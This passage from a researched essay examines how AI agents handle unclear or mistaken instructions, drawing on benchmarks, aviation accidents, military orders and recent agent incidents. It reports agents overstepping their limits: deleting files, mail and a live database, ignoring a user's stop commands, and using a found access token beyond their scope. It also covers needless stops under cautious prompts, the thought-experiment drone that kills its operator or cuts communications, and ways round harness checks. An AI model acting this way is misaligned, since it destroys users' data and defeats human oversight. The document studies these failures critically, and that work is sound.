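The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Within this group, being good at completing tasks did not make a model good at stopping. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

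A model that followed the decision rule would be more likely to stop when a mistake was harder to undo. But the models passed 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only required a report. The comparison is an imperfect test of caution about irreversible actions, because "changing something" includes saving a file, and a wrong report can also do lasting harm.

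More worryingly, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. By then, asking could no longer save the original seat. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the evidence had appeared in a tool's output. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the failed runs they examined.

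### "Finalize", "reconcile" and "clear"

The pairs with ambiguous instructions were among the harder ones, with scores from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5. Liu and colleagues describe several in which the instruction's meaning depended on one verb. "Finalize" could mean saving a document or sending it. "Reconcile" could mean reporting a discrepancy or placing an order to correct it, and "clear" could mean archiving, deleting or publishing. No model in these examples told the user that the word had more than one meaning.

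Some of the outcomes were harmless. Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean save, and GPT-4o took "reconcile" as a request for a report. The researchers call this safety by luck. They may be right, but the behaviour alone cannot prove it. Saving might also be the right choice under the decision rule, because the user can still send a saved document but cannot recall one that has been sent. The models should have added that they had saved the document and not sent it, since a user who meant "send" may otherwise believe that the recipient has it.

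Opus 4.7 made the mistake of clearing a usage history before finding out what the user meant by "clear each one up". In another task, it made the opposite mistake and asked for a customer's account number when it needed only the order number.

### Questions about software

Programmers often give coding agents short, incomplete requests, so several researchers have measured how much it helps when the agents ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real reports of software problems and used a model to shorten them until important details were missing. A second model, which had the full report, played the user and could answer the agent's questions.

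None of the six coding models asked questions without a prompt to do so. When they had to ask, they solved up to 74% more problems than they had from the shortened reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

Requiring a model to ask questions does not show whether it can tell when it needs to ask. The researchers therefore made questions optional, mixed full and shortened reports, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged asking.

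| Model | Prompt | Asked when the report was complete | Failed to ask when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Says that it may ask | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Says that asking is critical | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Says to check for missing information | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Says that asking is critical | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 0% | 100% |

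Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 on both counts, but Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen never asked. A deployer who copies a prompt that works for one model may find that another model asks needless questions or doesn't ask any.

Reading the code before asking also made a difference. The two Claude Sonnet models did this, then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen, when forced to ask, asked roughly six questions straight away and gained only slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user was unlikely to know. In terms of the rule, reading first raises p without burdening the user, and q is high for the remaining questions because the user can answer them.

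These models date from 2024 and 2025. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 100 projects based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The opening request left out much of what the client wanted, and a model playing the client had the missing details. GPT-5.6 Luna produced software that passed every test in 6% of the projects when it asked nothing, 49% when it asked questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

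If a job is worth $4,000 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, raising the chance of success by 43 percentage points is worth $1,720, enough to pay for a good deal of the client's time. The agents could have gained more, since they typically stopped asking when the client had fully explained only a third to a half of the missing requirements. The researchers had instructed the agents to ask, and the simulated client was always available and had its answers checked. The study therefore measures the value of asking questions, but not whether an agent would ask unprompted or a busy client would reply.

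### When the order is clear but mistaken

Sometimes an instruction is clear but the person giving it has made a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed this case mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person orders a robot to take one action at a time. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders something worse, though serious mistakes are less likely than slight ones. The robot does not know what the person wants.

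A literally obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person values each feature of an action, and then takes the action that scores best on that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. Its advantage over the obedient robot is

Δ = E[value of the action it takes − value of the action ordered]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best possible use of the orders, Δ is never negative, and the robot gains an advantage unless the person never makes mistakes. It can gain only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains, but the longer it takes to learn, because the orders are weaker evidence of what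 the person wants.

For example, suppose an archivist who has always filed harbour photographs under "Ships" tells an agent to file the next one under "Sheep". If the agent files it under "Ships", it has probably corrected a slip. But the photograph may show a flock of sheep boarding a ferry. An agent whose software records only the place and date of each picture would have no way to know this, and the same reasoning would lead it to overrule a correct order.

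In simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the obedient one. It is therefore safer to include too many features in the model than too few.

The theoretically best robot can go wrong if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. A simpler robot, which assumes whichever preferences make the past orders most probable (maximum likelihood), is unaffected by this error. It also follows the first order it receives, as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice.

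Milli and colleagues used that property to build a safety check. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it works out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. If the result often differs from the order, the robot is probably missing a feature that matters to the person, so it continues to obey. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

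The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err towards obedience for now. Every order in their model names exactly one action, so this conclusion doesn't support reading vague instructions literally. The model also gives the robot no way to ask questions. In the archivist's case, asking is clearly the best choice. The strange order means either that the archivist made a mistake or that the agent is missing something, and asking "Ships or sheep?" would settle which.

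### Does asking defeat the purpose of delegating?

People delegate work so that they can stop thinking about it, and an agent that keeps asking questions gives part of the work back. The decision rule accounts for this. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps and is 99% sure of each, a wrong step takes 30 minutes to repair, and a question takes one minute. Asking every time would take 300 minutes. Never asking would lead to three mistakes on average, which would take 90 minutes to repair, so the agent should proceed without asking.

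The objection is stronger when c is larger than it looks. A question that takes ten seconds to answer can stop an overnight job until morning. Each question can also make later ones less useful, because people who get many approval requests start approving them without reading them. Once that happens, q is no higher than p and asking achieves nothing.

Telling models to be more careful can also make them stop needlessly more often. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check each request and to refuse or ask if anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, which had rarely stopped before, raised its score on pairs from 40.1% to 62.9%, but its needless stops on sound tasks rose from 5.4% to 11.5%. Opus 4.7 already stopped often, and the instruction raised its needless stops from 18.8% to 40.7% of sound tasks and lowered its score on pairs from 59.1% to 51.2%.

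Asking questions before starting work can make them less of a burden. In the Upwork projects, agents that asked all their questions before coding did much better than agents that could ask throughout. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 49% of projects when it asked first and 26% when it could ask throughout, while GLM-5.3 Flash succeeded in 39% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that answers received partway through the work led agents to confuse old assumptions with new requirements. A client who answers all the questions at the start may get better software as well as fewer interruptions.

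Questions asked at the start cannot cover a problem that appears halfway through, such as a flight with no replacement. An agent can often hold off on the one irreversible step and continue with the rest. For smaller doubts, it can make a reversible choice and report it, as OpenAI's suggested text for GPT-6.2 Astra recommends.

No single person controls all the quantities in the rule. Operators know what they meant and how much an interruption would burden them. The deployer decides whether a deletion is permanent, and so largely determines L, while the developer's training affects how well the model judges its own chance of being right. An operator who types "don't ask me anything" accepts more wrong guesses in exchange for not being interrupted. It is much less reasonable to say the operator has also accepted the permanent loss of the original scans if the deployer could have kept a backup.

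## Commands to aircraft automation and military orders

Pilots were giving short commands to computers long before office workers had AI agents. An airliner's autopilot takes a number from a knob or a few letters from a keypad and steers accordingly, usually without checking what the pilot meant. Investigators have examined the resulting accidents in great detail, and after one of them a jury assigned each company a percentage of the fault. Armies have an even longer record of misread orders, although their subordinates were people who could ask questions.

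### When the mode changes the meaning

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine interprets a command. On an oven with a temperature mode and a timer mode, entering 180 sets either the temperature or the number of minutes. A person makes a mode error by entering a command that is right for one mode while the machine is in another, so the result differs from what they expected.

A vague instruction such as "make some room in this folder" gives a careful system a reason to ask what the operator meant. A mode error gives it no such reason, because the entry has exactly one meaning in the machine's current mode, and the operator is sure it means something else. The machine could catch the mistake only by detecting other evidence of it, such as a mountain ahead.

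*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes cases in which cockpit automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. These surprises start when the crew set the system to do something other than what they think they have set it to do. The surprise may come much later than the entry that caused it.

David Woods, one of the three, has also described automation as literal-minded. In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006), he and Erik Hollnagel contrasted machines with people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. They named the contrast after Norbert Wiener. They call a machine literal-minded when it cannot detect whether its model matches its actual situation, so it may do the right thing for circumstances that do not exist. This failing is wider than acting on the words alone, because a machine could interpret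 a command perfectly and still have the wrong model of its situation.

### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes several changes of plan. The pilots had intended to approach from one end of the runway and circle round to land from the other. The controller cleared them for a direct approach instead, but they were too high and too fast for it. They returned to their first plan, learned that three departing planes would delay them, and chose a longer procedure. The controller then offered radar guidance to shorten it, and they accepted.

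According to the investigators' conclusions, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew relaxed their attention while the controller guided them. The guidance did not line the plane up with the approach in time, and the pilots suddenly had to correct their direction, prepare the plane for landing and start the descent.

This type of approach has no radio beam to mark the descent, so the crew had to set the descent on the autopilot panel. Depending on the mode, the A320 let the pilot choose either a heading and a vertical speed or a track over the ground and an angle of descent. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the same display window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

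The two settings produce very different descent rates. A plane's vertical speed is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. At 137 knots, or about 13,900 feet per minute, an angle of 3.3 degrees gives 13,900 × 0.0577, or roughly 800 feet per minute. The Air Inter plane descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. At that rate, descending from 5,000 feet to the height of the crash site takes about 43 seconds, compared with three minutes at the correct rate.

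About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it. The plane then struck a wooded mountain at 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300 feet at that point, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. Eighty-seven people died. The plane had no ground proximity warning system, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, so the crew got no alarm.

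A mode error is the most likely explanation, but the investigators did not prove it. The cockpit recording suggested that the crew wanted a 3.3-degree descent. According to the English text of the findings published by the FAA (2022), the autopilot was "almost certainly" in the heading and vertical speed mode, and nobody changed the mode between the final turn and the crash. Radar controllers give pilots headings to fly, so the mode suited the turn, and the crew may have forgotten to switch it before setting an angle. The investigators could not rule out a fault in the panel. They still concluded that the design of the controls could have contributed, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

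The crew had instruments that showed how fast they were descending, and the investigators treated their failure to correct the rate as part of the key event. The captain had noticed a similar problem seven weeks earlier, when another A320 began descending at 5,000 feet per minute and he overrode the autopilot. But he had only 162 hours on the type, and on the night of the accident he was busy with several tasks. For someone that busy, a missing decimal point was a small clue to an error of about fourfold. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speeds as four digits, which makes the two settings much harder to confuse. The official report does not divide the blame, and it warns that using it for anything but preventing accidents could lead to wrong conclusions.

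### "R" for Rozo

American Airlines Flight 965 left Miami for Cali, Colombia, almost two hours late on 20 December 1995. Its Boeing 757 had a flight management computer, which steers the plane along a route of named points that the pilots enter on a keypad. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs the flight's last seven minutes from the recorders and from computer memory found in the wreckage.

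At 21:35 the controller cleared the flight to the Cali radio beacon and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua, a beacon on the way. The captain took this to mean "direct to Cali" and entered it. The computer removed every point between the plane and Cali from the display, including Tulua. This was a literal response, since a direct route has no intermediate points, but the pilots still needed to know when they passed Tulua. Boeing had developed a software change that kept such points on the display, but this plane did not have it.

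A minute later the controller offered a landing straight ahead on runway 19, so the crew would not have to fly past the airport and turn back. They accepted, although they now had to descend quickly and study a different chart. The captain asked whether they could go direct to Rozo, a beacon near the runway, and then fly the Rozo arrival. The controller said yes but again asked the crew to report at Tulua. The controller later told investigators that the captain's question had made little sense, because Rozo came at the end of the arrival. Aeronautica Civil found that the controller lacked the English, the training and the radar to discover what was wrong.

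The chart marked Rozo with the letter "R", so one of the pilots typed "R". The computer listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first, but Rozo was not among them. The pilot selected the first, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, about 132 miles away. The Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Blames Code in Computer for Colombia Crash* reports that American's investigators concluded the pilot was the captain, while the official report says only that it was one of the two.

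The plane turned left towards Bogotá and flew east for about a minute, still descending. The first officer asked where they were, and the captain replied, "I don't know ... what happened here?" They turned right, back towards the line of the runway, without realizing that mountains were now in between. The ground proximity alarm sounded at 21:41:15. The crew applied full power and raised the nose but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that they had extended to descend faster. The recording ended 13 seconds later. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. One study suggested that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes a second after starting to climb, the plane might have cleared the trees.

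The computer had no entry for Rozo under "R" because its database could hold only one beacon under that identifier. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the database, explained that the Colombian government had given the letter to both Rozo and Romeo. Jeppesen entered beacons at larger airports first, so Romeo got the letter, and the software rejected it for Rozo. Jeppesen then followed an industry standard and used Rozo's full name as its identifier, so a pilot could call it up only by typing "ROZO".

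The letter R meant one thing on paper and another in the database regardless of the plane's settings, so this was not a mode error. A human navigator who heard "go to R" during an approach to Cali would have known which beacon the captain meant, or at least objected to turning towards Bogotá. The computer had the destination in its memory but did not use it to interpret the letter.

The crew did have a chance to catch the mistake. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line appeared on the map, pointing off the edge to the east-northeast. The plane turned only after they pressed a second key to execute the change. The airline required its pilots to check the new course and get the other pilot's agreement before pressing that key. This step, like an AI agent's request for approval, helps only if the operator has time to check.

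### How the jury divided the fault

Aeronautica Civil attributed the accident to the crew and cleared the controller. All four of its probable causes concern what the crew did or failed to do, such as continuing the approach when they were confused. It listed the conflicting names and the disappearing points only as contributing factors.

The treaty that governed international flights let passengers recover more than $75,000 each only if they proved willful misconduct. In 1997 a federal judge ruled that any reasonable jury would find the pilots had committed it. The Eleventh Circuit overturned that ruling in *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999). It held that passengers had to show that the airline, through its pilots, actually knew that harm was likely, and that the judge should not have settled this question of fact without a trial.

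American wanted others to share the cost. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed it to pursue Jeppesen over the database and charts and Honeywell over the flight computer (*In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20*, 1998). In June 2000, after a nine-week trial, a jury found American 75% responsible, Jeppesen 17% and Honeywell 8%, according to CBS News' *Jury*. American and its insurers had already paid out $300 million. The other two companies' combined share of that would be $75 million, but the court left the amount they owed to later hearings.

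Juries do not explain their percentages, but the published evidence suggests that this one blamed American mainly for its pilots' actions. The airline had told them not to rely on Latin American controllers to keep them clear of mountains, and to stop descending whenever they were unsure of their position. Their flight plan included a written warning about terrain. They entered a new course without checking it and kept descending after they were lost.

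Jeppesen had labelled the beacon "R" on the chart but stored it as "ROZO" in the database, and Aeronautica Civil found that nobody had told the crew about the difference. According to Flight International, American said that Jeppesen and Honeywell had knowingly left the defect "uncorrected and unannounced for a number of years". The companies replied that a pilot could have called up the beacon correctly. Jeppesen had also followed the industry standard and explained most of its naming rules in its manual, but the jury still found the product defective. Honeywell's computer showed pilots Jeppesen's data, but Honeywell had not chosen the names, which may be why its share of the blame was the smallest.

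American accepted that its crew's mistakes were the main cause and said it agreed with the verdict, according to Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash*. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so American's 75% combines the share of the crew who typed the command with that of the airline that put them in the cockpit. The three figures add up to 100%, which leaves no share for the government that gave two beacons the same letter. They show how liability was divided among three companies and should not be read as a measure of how much each party contributed to the crash.

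The verdict shows that a supplier can be at fault even when a machine does exactly what its user typed. Jeppesen later changed how it identified such beacons, according to the University of Bielefeld's *Integrity of Navigation Data Used in FMS's*.

### Why military orders state a purpose

At the Battle of Balaclava in 1854, the British commander, Lord Raglan, sent his cavalry a written order to advance rapidly to the front and try to prevent the enemy "carrying away the guns". From high ground, Raglan could see Russian troops removing captured guns from a nearby ridge. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, could not see them from the valley below. He asked the messenger which guns Raglan meant, and the messenger reportedly waved an arm towards a Russian battery at the far end of the valley. The Light Brigade charged it, and more than a third of its roughly 670 men were killed or wounded.

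The order was clear to Raglan because of what he could see, but it was underspecified for Lucan. Lucan asked what it meant, but the person he asked did not know. An earlier order had told the cavalry to take any opportunity to recover the heights, and Raglan probably expected Lucan to read the two together. Afterwards Raglan told Lucan that a general of his rank should have used his discretion, but Lucan maintained that he had been obliged to obey.

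Modern armies try to prevent such failures by telling subordinates the purpose of their orders. Prussian commanders developed the practice in the nineteenth century because they could not foresee how a battle would go or send new orders fast enough to keep up. A US order now includes the task and the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at the end.

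Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge by dawn and finds that the enemy has already blown it up. If the purpose of the order was to get a brigade across the river, the company commander should look for another crossing and report it. If it was to keep enemy tanks from crossing, the enemy has done that, and the company can guard the nearest ford instead. The order's wording is the same in both cases, so the commander needs to know its purpose to decide what to do next.

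The method is demanding for subordinates. The US Army's 2019 manual on it, which calls it mission command, lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles. Subordinates have to notice when the situation no longer fits the order, which Woods and Hollnagel say a literal-minded machine cannot do. Subordinates also have to know how far their discretion extends. A captain who knows that the general wants the bridge must still follow the rules on when soldiers may open fire.

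The Cali crew had no way to tell their computer that they wanted to land at Cali without hitting a mountain. An operator can tell a language model the purpose of a task. But a statement of intent relies on the subordinate wanting the commander to succeed, and METR's tests of o3 showed that operators cannot assume this of a model.

### The drone story of 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone sent to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator who had to approve each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, he said, so it killed the operator when the operator refused a strike. After its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

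The story spread around the world within days as an account of an actual simulation. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real or simulated drone has behaved.

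As a thought experiment, the drone story clearly illustrates a badly written scoring function. Suppose there are ten sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on four. An obedient drone scores 6, while one that kills the operator and attacks every site scores 10. A 20-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the second drone's score to −10, but a drone that instead destroys the tower relaying the operator's orders avoids the penalty and still scores 10.

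The story also depends on a second mistake, which people who retell it seldom mention. Cutting off the operator helps only if the drone can fire without approval. If the weapon stayed locked until the operator approved each target, the drone could earn no more points after destroying the tower. So besides writing a poor scoring rule, the imaginary developers let the drone fire unless the operator said no, which is a much easier mistake to avoid.

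### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. US officials say the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that this judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. For example, a ship's crew might switch on a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each interception. Critics object that "appropriate" is vague enough to permit almost anything. The directive does require senior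 officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

It also addresses several problems that arose in the two air accidents. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and the system must show them its status, which should make mode errors less likely. Testing must show that the weapon works as expected under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attacks within limits of time and place that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This requirement works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached one of its limits.

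The directive requires the people who authorize, direct or carry out the use of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. According to the department's manual on that law, its rules impose obligations on people, not on the weapons themselves, so under US policy a commander cannot shift responsibility to the weapon.

### Can a commander answer for the machine's reading?

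During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. A person made the decision to fire but relied mostly on the Patriot's software, which had classified the plane as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. According to the British inquiry, the criteria for that class were broad because they covered many missiles from around the world instead of just those Iraq was likely to have. The plane's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

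Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that existing law would often hold no one responsible when a fully autonomous weapon killed unlawfully. A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and did not prevent or punish them. A machine cannot form a criminal intention, so it commits no crime for which the commander could be responsible, and the commander cannot punish it. Prosecutors could still charge a commander who deliberately used the weapon to kill civilians, but the two groups expected many cases to involve no such intent, leaving a responsibility gap.

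Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, had taken the opposite view in 2013. He argued that people decide how to program a weapon and when to use it, and that a commander who uses one where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians is directly responsible for an unlawful attack. On this view the commander answers for choosing the weapon, as with artillery, even though the machine is not a true subordinate.

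Much of the disagreement depends on what the commander could have foreseen. Schmitt's argument is convincing when a commander sends a weapon tested only in open desert into a crowded town. It is less helpful when a well-tested weapon misreads an order in a way that nobody expected. The commander may then be no more to blame than one whose missile has a faulty fin, though the comparison is imperfect because a fin does not interpret anything and engineers can test most of the ways it might break.

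The same is roughly true of a weapon with a few fixed settings, and there the US approach of holding the user responsible seems fair, provided the commander receives the test results. Testing covers much less of what could happen when a commander can give orders in ordinary language, because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and no test programme could try every wording an officer might use under fire. The commander can still reasonably be held responsible for where, when and what kinds of target such a weapon may attack, because the developer can build in those limits so that they do not depend on how the weapon interprets a sentence.

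## What happens when AI agents act on live systems

An office agent can have limits of this kind too. If the archivist's agent has permission to read the scans but not delete them, it cannot lose "Draft horses, 1911" however it interprets an instruction. But agents often run with all the permissions of the person who started them. Many also work on live systems, which people are using and which may hold the only current copy of their data. In several incidents since December 2025, a routine request led to a deletion that nobody wanted, and the people involved seldom agree on the cause.

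### From a request to a deletion

Suppose the archivist asks an agent to clear out the temporary files the scanning software leaves behind. The harness passes the request and the session's history to the model. It then checks the command the model proposes, may ask the archivist to approve it, and runs it.

Any of these steps can fail. A rule that the archivist gave earlier may be missing from the history. The model may guess wrongly which files are temporary, or guess correctly and type the wrong folder name. The harness may let a dangerous command through, and the archivist may approve it without understanding it. If the museum keeps no backup, the loss is permanent.

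Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards in six coding harnesses and found that the harness's check is weaker than it looks. A harness can stop its own file tools from touching a folder, but most agents can also run shell commands, which those rules do not cover. Many harnesses therefore check each command against a list of patterns, and Claude Code's list has about 150 rules. But a rule against "rm", the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a line of Python that deletes the same files.

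A sandbox, which closes off part of the computer, is harder to get around because it restricts what a command can reach, however the agent words it. But it doesn't protect the files inside it, and it blocks some legitimate work. When it blocks a command, harnesses often offer to run the command again outside the sandbox.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers post software faults, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from a public database of security flaws. Of these, 158 describe harm that happened, 49 demonstrate an attack that works, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers defined their labels by working through 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own, reviewed the rest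 and refined the definitions.

| Who or what contributed | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instruction not followed (56), hidden instructions from an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguard that failed (147), policy too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval request that did not show the effect (31) |

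The three totals add up to 491, so the average report involves 1.7 of the three. The labels also depend on judgement. YoloFS's project website, *The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse*, lists 226 reports for the harness instead of 218, probably from an earlier round of labelling.

A "wrong action" usually means that the model pursued the wrong goal or went beyond the scope of its task. One agent pursued the wrong goal when it deleted files that a user had told it to rename. Another went beyond its scope when it deleted all the project's code, although it was allowed to delete only the files it had created. Limiting which files the agent could change would have contained the second mistake, but it would not have helped much with the first, because renaming a file requires permission to change it.

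In 28 reports, the model lost an instruction because the harness replaced the older part of a long session with a summary, a process programmers call compaction. If the summary records what the agent has done but omits what the user prohibited, the model has no sign that the prohibition existed.

The damage was often serious. In 40% of the cases where the outcome is known, nobody could fully undo it. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

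The fuller version of the study's exclusion rule on the website leaves out cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action "and the agent performed it correctly". The deletion of "Draft horses, 1911" would probably be excluded, since the archivist asked for every file with "draft" in its name to be deleted. A deletion that followed "make some room in this folder" would be included. The collection therefore favours cases where agents assumed too much and provides little evidence about literal obedience.

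### Why people approve everything

Reviewing 300 approval requests in a session at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, which may be more time than the agent saves. Many people start approving requests without reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Others switch to what programmers call "YOLO mode", in which the harness lets the agent act without approval.

Users can't always tell what a command will do by reading the approval request. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. In one of the study's examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in one file. Codex displayed a dense script, and the user chose the option to approve it and not be asked again about "sed -i". That command can rewrite any file the user has permission to change, so approving one small edit removed the check on every later edit made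 with "sed -i".

Users who turn off approval prompts accept some risk, but the builder of the harness decided how many questions to ask and how to word them. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system, YoloFS, that prompts users less often. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them at the end, and interrupts only for sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But a file system can only protect files, and the incidents at Amazon, in Summer Yue's inbox and at PocketOS all happened on remote services.

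### Amazon and the Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers running them, with the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. A senior employee said that this outage and another involving the Amazon Q Developer tool were small but "entirely foreseeable". The Decoder summarizes the newspaper's report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

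Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said AI was not the cause. It argued that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Only one service, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, the company also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

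Much of both accounts could be true. The broad permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did, and an engineer with the same permissions might have tried a less drastic repair. Neither account includes the instruction Kiro received, so any classification is provisional. If the engineer asked for a repair and left the method open, the instruction was underspecified and Kiro used a method the engineer would not have accepted. Deleting and rebuilding the environment may even have satisfied the wording of such an instruction, though the wording did not require it.

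The phrase "user error" also suggests that one person made the mistake. The engineer was the operator, but Amazon employed the engineer, controlled access to the system, and built and deployed Kiro. Blaming the access controls protects the reputation of a product Amazon sells, but the fault still lies within Amazon. The company later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That remedy fits its diagnosis of a permissions problem, but it also implies a gap in the company's procedures, not just in one engineer's settings.

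### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting messages in bulk.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then told it "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02. By 6:03 she was typing in capitals. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but she wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which removed her instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents this explanation as Yue's belief.

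If she is right, the harness lost a clear instruction. But compaction doesn't explain well why the stop messages had no effect, because they were recent and clear. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current run of commands, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Either way, users need a stop control that works regardless of what the model does.

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have given that answer whether or not it had the rule while it was deleting. The reply therefore doesn't disprove her explanation, even though it seems to contradict it.

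Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". That is too harsh on her as an operator, because she stated her wish exactly and tested the agent first, although on an inbox too small to expose the fault. But she was also the deployer, and she let the agent delete mail at a stage when it only needed to read it. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted her mail even after losing the instruction.

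### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in the company's test environment. By Crane's account, the agent encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, a kind of password for software, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume, in nine seconds according to Farrant's report.

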